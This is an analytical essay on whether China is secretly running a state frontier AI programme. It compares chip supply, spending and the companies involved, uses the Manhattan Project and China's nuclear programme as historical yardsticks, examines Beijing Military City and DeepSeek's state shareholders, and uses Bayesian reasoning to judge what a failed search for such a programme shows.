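# Does China have a hidden state-run AI programme? Spending, debt and chips compared with the United States

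## What a hidden Chinese AI programme would be

A hidden Chinese AI programme would be a secret state project to train AI models at or near the level of the world's best. Nobody has shown publicly that one exists. Some observers suspect one because China's visible spending on AI is a small fraction of America's, yet its best models trail the American ones by months rather than years. They conclude that there must be spending they cannot see. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, describes a form of this worry in American policy debate. People ask whether China has a "secret advantage" even though Chinese models keep ranking behind in evaluations. Qian thinks the worry comes more from psychology than from evidence.

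Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones differ, partly because they measure different things. In May 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, about eight months behind the leading American models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautioned that the agency probably has a political agenda, and that an independent index showed the gap holding steady while the agency found it widening. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the gap at four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

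In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between DeepSeek and its US rivals at 3%. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, the figure comes from a single benchmark on which a newer DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. DeepSeek ranked only sixth, so the leading scores on that test are close together and a small difference in score may hide a larger one in ability. On a broader index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the best Chinese model in late November scored 47 and the best American one 65. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave an estimated lag of up to nine months. A lag in months is more useful than a percentage, which depends heavily on the choice of test, and most of the 2026 estimates fall between four and nine months.

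### Money, chips and companies

The largest expense in AI is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and the chips inside them. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) links this spending to the current surge in American investment. The biggest spenders are hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba that run very large cloud data centres.

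Capex buys compute, the processing power needed to train an AI model and run it for users. Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent or H100e, equal to the peak arithmetic speed of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. Two chips of half that speed make one H100e. The unit doesn't measure memory or the connections between chips, both of which matter when thousands of chips train one model together, so a cluster of many slow chips can perform worse than its H100e total suggests.

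American and allied export controls restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, says these controls are the main reason for the remaining gap in compute, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, a summary of CNBC's reporting on the Commission's 2026 report. Chinese companies have reduced the effect of the controls by remotely renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this practice.

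The Chinese organisations that compete near the frontier (the level of the most capable general-purpose models) are companies. Alibaba (shopping and cloud computing), Tencent (games and the WeChat messaging service), ByteDance (the company behind TikTok) and Baidu (search) are internet giants with AI laboratories. Huawei, which makes telecoms equipment, designs the Ascend chips, a domestic substitute for Nvidia's. DeepSeek is a much smaller laboratory that few people had heard of before early 2025, when its sudden success wiped a trillion dollars off American technology shares. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, are also smaller than the internet giants. Mehran Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier champions with a changing group of dozens in China. Many of these Chinese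 firms publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so outsiders can test them.

### The Manhattan Project as a yardstick

The usual model for a secret state effort on this scale is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts its cost from 1942 to 1946 at $2.2 billion, or about $22 billion in 2008 prices. In its peak year, the project accounted for 0.4% of American GDP and 1% of federal spending. A note to those figures gives the peak year as 1946, which looks like a mistake. Monthly accounts that the nuclear historian Stan Norris posted beneath Alex Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) show $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946, and only the 1944 sum is large enough to be 0.4% of GDP.

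The project's original estimate was $148 million for 1942 to 1944, about a fifteenth of the final cost. The Federation of American Scientists puts the overrun at fivefold, apparently from a different starting figure. Secrecy made it easier for the cost to grow. The Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project.

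The Manhattan Project had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944, less than two years after it had been little more than theory. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history by Gosling (2010), rounds the peak to 130,000 and compares the operation in size to the American car industry. Turnover was high, so many more people worked on the project than were employed at any one time. Wellerstein finds about 610,000 hires by the end of 1946, and estimates that half a million people, or one American in 250, worked on the bomb during the war.

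Hardly any of the Manhattan Project's workers designed the bomb. Los Alamos, the design laboratory in New Mexico, employed a couple of thousand people at most. The great majority built and ran the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State. General Leslie Groves commanded these three main sites and the smaller ones elsewhere. Most of the workers did not know what they were making. The public found out on 6 August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

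An AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would also combine a small design group with a much larger industrial operation. The design work might need no more people than Los Alamos did, and a group of that size is comparatively easy to hide. The counterpart of Oak Ridge would be the data centre, with its chips and electricity supply. China is worse placed here than wartime America, which built its own uranium plants, because it must either obtain the best chips despite export bans or make slower ones at home.

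### How the name came into AI policy

Americans brought the Manhattan Project into the AI debate. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) traces the idea to years of talk in Silicon Valley, which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought to a wider public. On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission listed the idea first among the recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire artificial general intelligence, or AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

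AGI usually means AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. The Commission's definition began close to this but added that such systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is a much higher bar. Its practical proposals were more modest than the name "Manhattan Project" suggests. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue. The plan, which the Commission published, resembled a very large procurement programme, with no central laboratory like Los Alamos and no single director like General Groves.

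A year later President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which he called "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, puts the Energy Department in charge of a shared platform of supercomputers, scientific data and AI models for research in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology. The department has 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to attempt a first working demonstration, and must then report to the president every year. Scientific American pointed out that the order set no budget. The order limits the work to what Congress funds.

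Chinese officials and scientists launched the country's counterpart just as publicly, at a press conference on 23 December 2025, according to The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system*. The AI research system runs on a network of more than 30 supercomputing centres that serves more than a thousand agencies, companies, universities and institutes.

In all these cases, "Manhattan Project" conveys urgency and national ambition but no longer secrecy. People who suspect a Chinese Manhattan Project mean a secret programme like the original, so a grand national AI plan announced in Beijing is not evidence for what they suspect.

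### Three hypotheses

In one version of the claim, the Chinese state is secretly training frontier models of its own. It might be trying to catch up with the best public models, or it might already be ahead. Being ahead is a much stronger claim, because it would require either more compute than the leading American companies use or a discovery they have not made. China would also have to beat models that these companies have not released to the public, such as Anthropic's Mythos, which was given only to selected companies and organisations.

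In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joe Webster suspects that a military command complex may conceal an AGI data centre. Webster concedes that there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, but adds that a covert programme would try to hide such evidence. That is surely true, so the suspicion has to rest on some other prediction that could turn out false.

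The Chinese models that trail by only a few months are the public ones, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and their competitors. Secret state spending could explain their quality only if the state passed something on to these companies, such as methods, trained models or chips. Otherwise, the strength of the public models is no evidence of a secret programme. A simpler possible explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many in the industry believe that Chinese laboratories have gained a good deal from this, though Tom's Hardware notes that several of the laboratories dispute it.

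A rival view is that the effort is commercial and visible, and that companies do the frontier work mostly with money that appears in accounts, loans and published state funds. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming at AGI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that Beijing has little need to seize private companies because it already has many ways to steer them, from data rules to the allocation of compute. It adds that a takeover might drive away the researchers the laboratories depend on.

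A middle view is that China is running an open drive with secret parts. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* describes a "new national system", the Communist Party's term for concentrating state, company and laboratory resources on chosen technologies. The state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, with AGI as one of the goals. This reading relies on official documents, and the Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, so the translation may overstate the ambition. The secret parts would be supporting projects, such as a reported effort to build advanced chipmaking machines, while known companies would still train the leading models.

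How much China wants AGI is a separate question from whether it is hiding a programme. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* stages a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China is racing to AGI. The believer could be right even if China has no secret laboratory, because a government that badly wants AGI can leave the work to companies that publish their models.

The three views lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can at least partly check.

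| | Hidden frontier programme | Commercial and visible effort | Open drive with secret parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Very large sums missing from company accounts and published budgets | Company accounts, loans and published state funds cover nearly everything | Mostly visible, plus secret budgets for a few supporting projects |
| Chips | A large stock of advanced chips that no known company uses | Supply roughly matches the needs of known users | Known users hold most chips; secret work aims at making more |
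| Sites | At least one very large data centre with no commercial purpose | Company data centres, public computing centres and rented capacity abroad | The same, plus some closed laboratories or factories |
| People | Leading AI researchers disappear from companies, universities and journals | Researchers publish, change jobs and found companies | AI researchers stay visible; some specialists, for example in chipmaking, do not |

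A hidden programme that is also ahead of the public frontier would need more money and chips, unless it has found a far more efficient method. Some evidence fits more than one column. Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it cannot get enough advanced chips. A commercial industry under export controls would face such shortages, but so would companies if the state were quietly taking chips for itself. Only a count of the total chip supply can distinguish the two explanations.

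Every large state does some classified military work on AI, so such work is not in itself evidence of a hidden frontier programme. The People's Liberation Army is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips for military uses, according to the Commission's 2026 report as summarised by UA.News. In the United States, The Cairo Review describes the use of Anthropic's Claude in classified government settings, and cites reports that the National Security Agency used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. In those cases a government put a company's model to secret use, much as a Chinese army unit does when it adapts a DeepSeek model for intelligence analysis. Evidence for a hidden frontier programme would have to show the state itself training a general-purpose model in secret, with enough compute to come near the best in the world.

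## The case that China is hiding a frontier AI programme

Most people who suspect a hidden programme say it is prudent to assume one exists, though few say outright that it does. Michael Kuiken, a member of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, told a Washington audience in May 2025 that China was doing better than Americans thought. "I assume that their best is behind the curtain," he said, according to The Washington Times (2025). *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) cites the China specialist Julian Gewirtz on the possibility that China is covertly committed to reaching AGI before the United States.

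Four arguments support the assumption. China has built strategic weapons in secret before, it has a motive to do the same with AI, and it has at least one site where it could. Outsiders would also find no evidence of a programme that was hidden well.

### The precedent of the bomb

"Two Bombs, One Satellite" is the Chinese name for the state programme that gave the country nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and a satellite. Mao Zedong and the Party leadership decided to build an atomic bomb in January 1955. The Soviet Union helped at first, but in 1959 it refused to supply a sample weapon, and in 1960 it withdrew its advisers, during a famine that killed tens of millions of Chinese. China continued alone, testing an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, and launching its first satellite on 24 April 1970. It took China 32 months to go from the atomic to the hydrogen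 bomb, compared with more than seven years for the United States.

To build the nuclear bomb, China had to create a whole industry, including uranium mines, an enrichment plant at Lanzhou, a reactor complex in the Gansu desert, a design centre on the Qinghai plateau and a test range at Lop Nur in Xinjiang. The physicist Wang Ganchang worked under a false name for 17 years. Blaze Media's *Inside China's plan to beat the US at big tech forever* compares the bomb programme to China's current project to build advanced chipmaking machines, where engineers reportedly also use false names.

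Those who suspect a hidden AI programme see this as evidence of China's will and capacity. They argue that a government that managed this while its people starved and both superpowers opposed it could surely build a secret data centre now that it has the world's second-largest economy. The inference is fair, and it is a good reason not to dismiss the suspicion without examining it.

The bomb programme is a weaker precedent for secrecy, because American intelligence knew about it. Spy planes and satellites photographed the Lanzhou plant and the Lop Nur range. In August 1964 American analysts concluded that Lop Nur was almost certainly a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months. On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that China might soon test a bomb, and 17 days later it did. China had still hidden how close it was to a bomb and which material it would use.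 The analysts doubted that it had enough plutonium for a test that year, but the bomb used enriched uranium. If AI followed the same pattern, Washington would know that a large Chinese project existed but would misjudge its progress.

Jacob Stokes, who studies Asian security at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers AI harder to monitor than nuclear work in many respects. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) summarises his argument that chips, data centres, electricity, software and skilled staff all have civilian uses, so finding them does not prove that a secret programme exists. An enrichment plant has far fewer innocent explanations. Bombs and satellites also become visible at the first test or launch, whereas a state could use an AI model secretly for years.

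In another way, a frontier AI programme is harder to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. China's first bomb came nearly two decades after America's and still changed China's position in the world, but an AI model that far behind would be of little use, and one a year behind is no longer at the frontier. To keep up, a hidden programme would need new chips and larger sites every year or two, and each round of building would give outsiders another chance to notice.

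### Zhu Songchun's proposal

The best-known evidence of motive comes from Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist who left a long career in the United States in 2020 and now directs a state-backed AGI institute. In March 2023 he submitted a proposal to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the national legislature. According to the translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, he wanted China to raise AGI to the level of a modern "Two Bombs, One Satellite". He called AGI the information-technology equivalent of the atomic bomb and said it would decide international scientific competition for the next ten to twenty years.

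Zhu said that six months earlier many Chinese experts had thought AGI was unreachable, but that ChatGPT had since changed the public's mind. He cited Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, which was more than $3 billion by 2022 with another $10 billion to follow, and over $2 billion of American funding for AGI work in university laboratories. He asked the state to plan clusters of research, industry and investment funds under domestic control.

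Interest in AGI in China extends beyond Zhu. The *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that he made the same comparison in declarations to state bodies, so officials had heard it. In January 2025 the Chinese military's newspaper printed Rong and Hu's *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025). China's current five-year plan mentions exploring paths towards AGI. Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by CNAS, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, though it does not guide Chinese AI in the way it guides Silicon Valley.

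Webster adds a reason outsiders might underestimate Chinese ambitions. He thinks the Party regards AGI as a possible source of rival power, so Chinese technologists have an incentive to keep quiet about it even if they privately expect it soon. But the same fear would give the Party a reason to hold back on AGI. Webster finds little public evidence that the Chinese state sees an AGI breakthrough as a threat that calls for extreme measures.

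Zhu's proposal can also count against the suspicion, because people rarely petition for something they already have. Zhu told the conference that China's gap with the United States might keep widening and that he hoped to get the country's attention. Other delegates in March 2023 described an effort with nobody in charge. Kou Gang, a professor of big data, complained that computing centres in different regions worked separately and that institutions building large models copied and competed with one another more than they cooperated. Liu Qingfeng, the president of the voice-recognition company iFlytek, asked the state to create a public computing platform where laboratories could train models. Several people well placed to hear of a central programme apparently knew of none at the time.

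Zhu was still dissatisfied two years later. In March 2025 he criticised government agencies' "severely inadequate understanding" of AI and warned of "chaotic investment", as Cai (2025) reported in the South China Morning Post. These complaints suggest that the state had not approved his moonshot.

China could still have decided to start a secret programme later, or earlier without Zhu's knowledge. Scientists inside a secret project do not usually tell colleagues outside it, and Zhu's need to fund his institute would be enough to explain his appeal. Physicists warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939, three years before the Manhattan Project began, but they did so privately, while Zhu spoke at one of the most closely watched events in Chinese politics. His proposal is moderate evidence that no such programme existed in early 2023 and weak evidence about the years since.

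Another difficulty with citing Zhu as evidence is that he wants a different kind of AI. His institute has chosen not to build very large language models, according to CSET. In a January 2025 speech, which CSET translated as *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, he argued against concentrating on models that need huge amounts of data and compute, and for approaches such as modelling human cognition. Even if Beijing had secretly adopted his whole plan, it probably would not have built an enormous hidden data centre, and the plan would not explain why Chinese chatbots are only months behind American ones.

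### Beijing Military City

In late January 2025 the Financial Times reported on satellite images of a building site south-west of Beijing. The site is about 30 km from the capital and covers at least 1,500 acres (600 hectares), according to AsiaNews (2025). American officials think it will be a wartime command centre with bunkers for China's leaders. Taiwan News reported that work probably began in mid-2024. Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that interprets satellite imagery, saw signs of several possible underground facilities linked by passages, but said he needed more data to be sure.

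Nobody had seen soldiers at the site, but guards turned visitors away and signs banned drones and photography. A former US intelligence official expected the complex to replace the command centre China built in the Western Hills during the Cold War, according to Global Construction Review. The Chinese embassy in Washington said it was not aware of the details.

In August 2025 Webster wrote that China might also be considering an AGI data centre at the complex, which has become known as Beijing Military City. He gave his reasons in a later post. A command centre would already explain the guards and the secrecy, and satellites could not see underground halls. The site has room to grow, for instance over a neighbouring golf course, and nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the machines and partly mask their heat.

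His technical argument is that a state trying to train the largest possible model would prefer one giant campus to several smaller ones, and that Beijing Military City is one of the few secure sites that might be big enough. Training a large model can take hundreds of thousands of processors, which must exchange results constantly. If they are far apart, each exchange takes longer and expensive chips sit idle.

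Webster accepts that the complex is probably a command centre but suggests it may also be a data centre. He admits that no public evidence shows AI computing there. He bases this on his own check for data-centre equipment, which he calls preliminary and non-specialist.

One of his comparisons is misleading because he sets the Beijing site's 1,500 acres of land against the floor area of Meta's planned data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Meta announced four million square feet of floor space, or about 92 acres, but the land comes to some 2,250 acres, so the American site is larger. The popular claim that Beijing Military City is ten times the size of the Pentagon also compares land with floor space, of which the Pentagon has about 150 acres. The Beijing site is still big enough for a very large data centre, but it is not unusually big for one.

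The larger weakness is that nearly everything on Webster's list would be there even without a data centre. A bunker for the Chinese leadership needs guards, tunnels and plenty of land anyway, and the lake is part of the landscape. These features mean a data centre could fit, but they hardly make one more likely. Power lines and cooling plant far beyond a bunker's needs would make one more likely, but Webster looked for these and didn't find them.

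If work on the complex began in mid-2024, it also had no part in the DeepSeek models that surprised the world a few months later. It is a poor hiding place, because American intelligence has been studying it since at least January 2025. Stokes's point about civilian equipment suggests that the state could hide its computers better in an ordinary-looking commercial data centre, among the many that China already has. Claims that China owns a great deal of unreported "dark" compute would make more sense if it were in buildings of that kind, but they would also be harder to test, because there would be no particular site to examine.

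### Scenarios of a centralised push

Several writers have imagined how China might bring its AI work under central control. The most influential version is *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, China's leader, alarmed at falling behind, begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. The best researchers gradually join a collective led by a fictional company called DeepCent. The state builds a guarded "Centralized Development Zone" beside the Tianwan nuclear power station and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI chips. Chinese spies then steal the leading American model.

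The story gives the suspicion a plausible sequence of events, but the programme it describes isn't really hidden, since American officials know about the zone and discuss attacking it. Centralisation also doesn't put China ahead in the story, because the country starts with about 12% of the world's AI compute and has to steal models it cannot train. The date given for the takeover has also passed, and in late 2026 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the internet giants were still releasing competing models.

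Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, used a similar idea in a crisis exercise. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants received fictional intelligence reports that the Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. The exercise shows how hard such news would be to assess, because participants had to judge whether that timetable was technically believable before they could decide how to respond. It is not evidence of a real plan.

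ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in the summer of 2026, describes a Chinese company training a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In one of three scenarios, the state conceals the model only after it is trained, keeping it inside laboratories and ministries so that outsiders hear no more than rumours. The idea had some basis in current policy, since Reuters had reported on 7 July that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Such concealment seems the most plausible way for China to get a secret frontier model. A known company would have trained it on known chips, so it would need no secret data centre or hidden spending, unlike the Manhattan Project that people suspect.

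Kuiken thought an American AGI programme would need $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, while in the RAND exercise China spent $200 billion. The smaller sum would be much easier to hide.

### What a failed search proves

Webster says that a covert programme would hide its traces, which implies that a lack of evidence proves little. Whether that is right depends on how likely outsiders would be to find such a programme if it existed.

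Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dependence exact. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to the programme before anyone looks, and let *d* be the chance that a search would find it if it were there. Assume that searches never produce false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the probability becomes

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

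Suppose someone starts with a 20% belief that China has a hidden programme. Out of 100 such cases, 20 have a programme and 80 do not. If the chance of detection is 50%, the search exposes ten of the 20 programmes. The search finds nothing in the other 90 cases, ten of which have a programme, so the probability falls to 10 in 90, or about 11%. The table gives the results for other values. The starting beliefs are only illustrations.

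| Belief before the search | After failure, if detection chance is 20% | If it is 50% | If it is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 9.1% |

If the search had a 20% chance of detecting a hidden programme, the argument from concealment holds up well. Someone who initially put the probability of such a programme at 20% should still put it near 17%, and can reasonably say that the failed search settled nothing. The argument fails if the chance of detection was 90%, because even someone who started at 50% should then drop to 9%.

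An intelligence agency might find the programme and say nothing, so the public is less likely to learn of it than the agency is. If agencies had an 80% chance of finding it and the news then had an even chance of getting out, the public would have a 40% chance of learning of it. Someone who thought it 20% likely that the programme exists should then lower that estimate only to 13% after hearing nothing. Governments sometimes publish such findings, as Rusk did in 1964. But CNAS urges Washington to develop a technically sophisticated way of tracking what goes into AGI, which suggests that present methods could miss such a programme.

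Each year without detection makes a hidden programme less likely. If searches had a 20% chance of finding one each year, and each year's search were independent of the last, the chance of finding it within five years would be 67%. Five years of finding nothing would then lower a starting belief of 20% to below 8%. The drop would be smaller if the searches were not independent. For example, a programme that escaped notice one year because its computers were deep underground could escape notice the next year for the same reason.

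A lack of evidence cannot make a hidden programme more likely. Some suspicious readers treat it as a sign of how well China keeps its secrets, but if there were no programme, there would never be any trace of one. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability that a programme exists or, if such a programme would be impossible to detect, leaves it unchanged.

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb. A similar gap in Chinese AI research would be real evidence of a hidden programme. Chinese officials say less about AGI than American companies do, but they never said much about it, so nothing has disappeared. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* describes how foreigners respond to this lack of information by speculating about a Chinese Manhattan Project.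 Chinese scientists have published a good deal on general AI. In a study of that work, CSET found the research spread over a broad pool of talent, with the greatest concentration around Beijing.

A larger programme is also more likely to be detected. A few hundred researchers with several thousand chips might well escape notice for years, but they could reach the frontier only with a method far more efficient than anyone else's. A programme that relied on computing power would need a data centre comparable to those of the leading American companies, and secrecy is a much less convincing explanation for finding no trace of something that large.

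## The case that China's frontier AI is commercial and visible

The simplest reason to think China has no hidden programme is that the companies releasing its best models also do its most advanced research. On this view, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and their rivals compete for customers, staff and chips, while the government mainly wants useful applications from them. The state steers these companies and has begun to buy shares in DeepSeek, but has no better laboratory of its own.

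### What Beijing wants from AI

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged its debate between a believer and a sceptic, who disagree partly over how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The Politburo, the Communist Party's inner leadership, used the phrase in spring 2023 for a technology it wanted developed. The believer translates it as artificial general intelligence and concludes that China's leaders had adopted Silicon Valley's goal. The sceptic replies that it can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that handles many tasks instead of one. A couple of months after the Politburo's call, the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the phrase in the general-purpose sense. Party media often clarify major announcements this way, so the sceptic probably has the right translation for 2023.

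The sceptic also points to the small scale of state-funded AI projects. A national AI "megaproject" had a budget of only about $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo meeting, the industry ministry included AGI in a funding round and grouped it with humanoid robots and the metaverse. But the projects it described aimed for data centres with just 1,024 GPUs (the processors that train AI models) by 2025, while American companies were building clusters about a hundred times as large.

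The believer answers that China would build giant clusters if export controls didn't keep the chips out. The sceptic points to estimates that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. Those chips went to many small data centres, many of them partly idle. This is the debate's most useful evidence on whether a hidden programme exists, because a state in a secret race would want its chips in one place. However, such estimates would miss a concealed stock of chips.

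The two also disagree about China's caution. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but waited months for permission to open it to the public. Ding Xuexiang said that China would not "blindly follow trends" or compete without restraint. He heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body that has directed national technology policy since 2023 and publishes neither its budget nor its plans. The believer calls his statement diplomacy, meant to keep the Americans calm, and it may have been. The Baidu delay is harder to explain that way, because a leading Chinese company lost time against its American rivals.

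A founder's ambition to build AGI is not a sign of a state project, since OpenAI's founders had the same ambition and started a private laboratory. Those who believe China has a hidden state programme still find their strongest argument in what the founders of its AI companies have said. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has named AGI as his company's goal, and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it the only thing worth doing in the next ten years.

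ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won the debate. It found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon, and no central push to build it. Even the Bank of China's pledge of a trillion yuan over five years covered the whole AI industry. ChinaTalk warned that it had judged only China's intent, not its capability, and that arguments from early 2025 could date quickly. Most of the debate's evidence also comes from public statements and budgets, which are a good guide to whether China is racing openly, but a government would leave a secret programme out of them.

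### AGI in the five-year plan and Xi's speech

The wording has since changed. China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes both exploring paths to *tongyong rengong zhineng* and developing general-purpose large models. As Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, the plan treats these as two different things, so the sceptic's milder translation, which was reasonable in 2023, is now wrong.

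Qian nevertheless calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and where the plan does mention it, the verb is "explore". The Jamestown Foundation reads such documents as signs of a much firmer commitment.

Many Chinese scientists also mean something different by AGI. Silicon Valley's favoured route is software that writes better software, while leading Chinese researchers more often describe a machine that learns by acting in the physical world. Zheng Nanning, a professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a session chaired by Xi Jinping, holds a similar view. A state programme based on this view would need robots and factories as well as data centres, and would probably progress more slowly. Qian thinks the chip shortage helped make the idea attractive.

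Counting mentions of AGI is a poor way to measure China's ambition or ability in AI. Chinese hobbyists can use the term to mean hardly anything. Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* examined a community site called "Way to AGI" and found only two articles about AGI itself among hundreds of documents, many of them about making money from chatbots. Companies can also do serious work without using the term. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code, which an American laboratory might have advertised as a step towards self-improving AI.

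The government gives more weight to "AI+", its drive to put AI into industries and public services. This continues an older view among Chinese leaders, who used to think of AI mainly as a set of specific applications, such as surveillance cameras, speech recognition and factory automation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Some state-backed laboratories now present their AGI research as a contribution to AI+, according to Qian, so the policy also funds some more ambitious work. However, the laboratories publish that work, and they would hardly need to justify it this way to win official support if the leadership were already secretly committed to AGI.

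Xi gave his fullest speech on AI in July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion among its staff, he strongly endorsed open-source AI and called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep the technology under human control. In the discussion, Aqib Zakaria says he thinks Beijing regards AI much as it regards the internet, as something to spread widely and protect with good cybersecurity. Jordan Schneider, the host, is warier, recalling that Xi praised openness at Davos in 2017 only weeks before China began putting economic pressure on South Korea. The Shanghai speech was also written partly for foreign listeners, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what the state does in private.

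### DeepSeek's new shareholders

DeepSeek used to be the best example of a Chinese laboratory with no state funding. Liang paid for it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he also owns. In the first half of 2026 DeepSeek sought outside money, and the government's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund discussed taking part, at one stage as the lead investor. The fund eventually invested about $150 million of the more than $7.4 billion raised, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Liang invested around $3 billion himself.

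The state fund held about 0.28% of DeepSeek, according to company records reported in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026). Other outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages and received no votes, while the fund bought its shares directly and can vote them, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). The fund's stake is too small to outvote anyone, though the Chinese state can influence companies without owning shares in them.

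State-backed investors supplied 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in its second round in October, up from 2% in the first round, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek第2輪千億融資 騰訊寧王領跑 引30家投資人入場*. They included the telecoms operator China Mobile and the brokerage CITIC Securities, which invested 8 billion yuan each. The state-backed share was about 28 billion yuan, or roughly $4 billion. At the reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, that buys less than 5% of the company.

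DeepSeek is therefore less independent than it was, and Chinese AI can no longer be described as purely private. But the state's involvement has been easy to follow. The investors' names reached the press within weeks, and DeepSeek is now preparing to list its shares in Shanghai, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*. Listed companies have to publish accounts, so it would be strange for Beijing to allow a listing if it wanted DeepSeek as a front for secret work.

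### What the model register covers

Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register generative AI models with the authorities before offering them to the public. Qian, in *China's AI Landscape*, analysed more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025. She used one set of filings to find out who had built or deployed each model, where and when. She used another, which lists functions such as generating text or video, to see what the leading companies were trying to sell. Her work builds partly on Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, which counted 3,739 registered tools in April 2025 and found that regulators were approving 250 to 300 more each month.

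Private companies dominated development and deployment throughout the period. State-owned firms were a distant second, with seven models from the computing group Inspur, five from China Telecom and three from China Mobile. Universities and government bodies mostly built specialised tools, such as a civil engineering model from Tongji University in Shanghai. DeepSeek and Moonshot concentrated on large general-purpose models, but most leading developers worked on a range of products with obvious buyers, including shopping assistants and virtual presenters for live-streamed sales.

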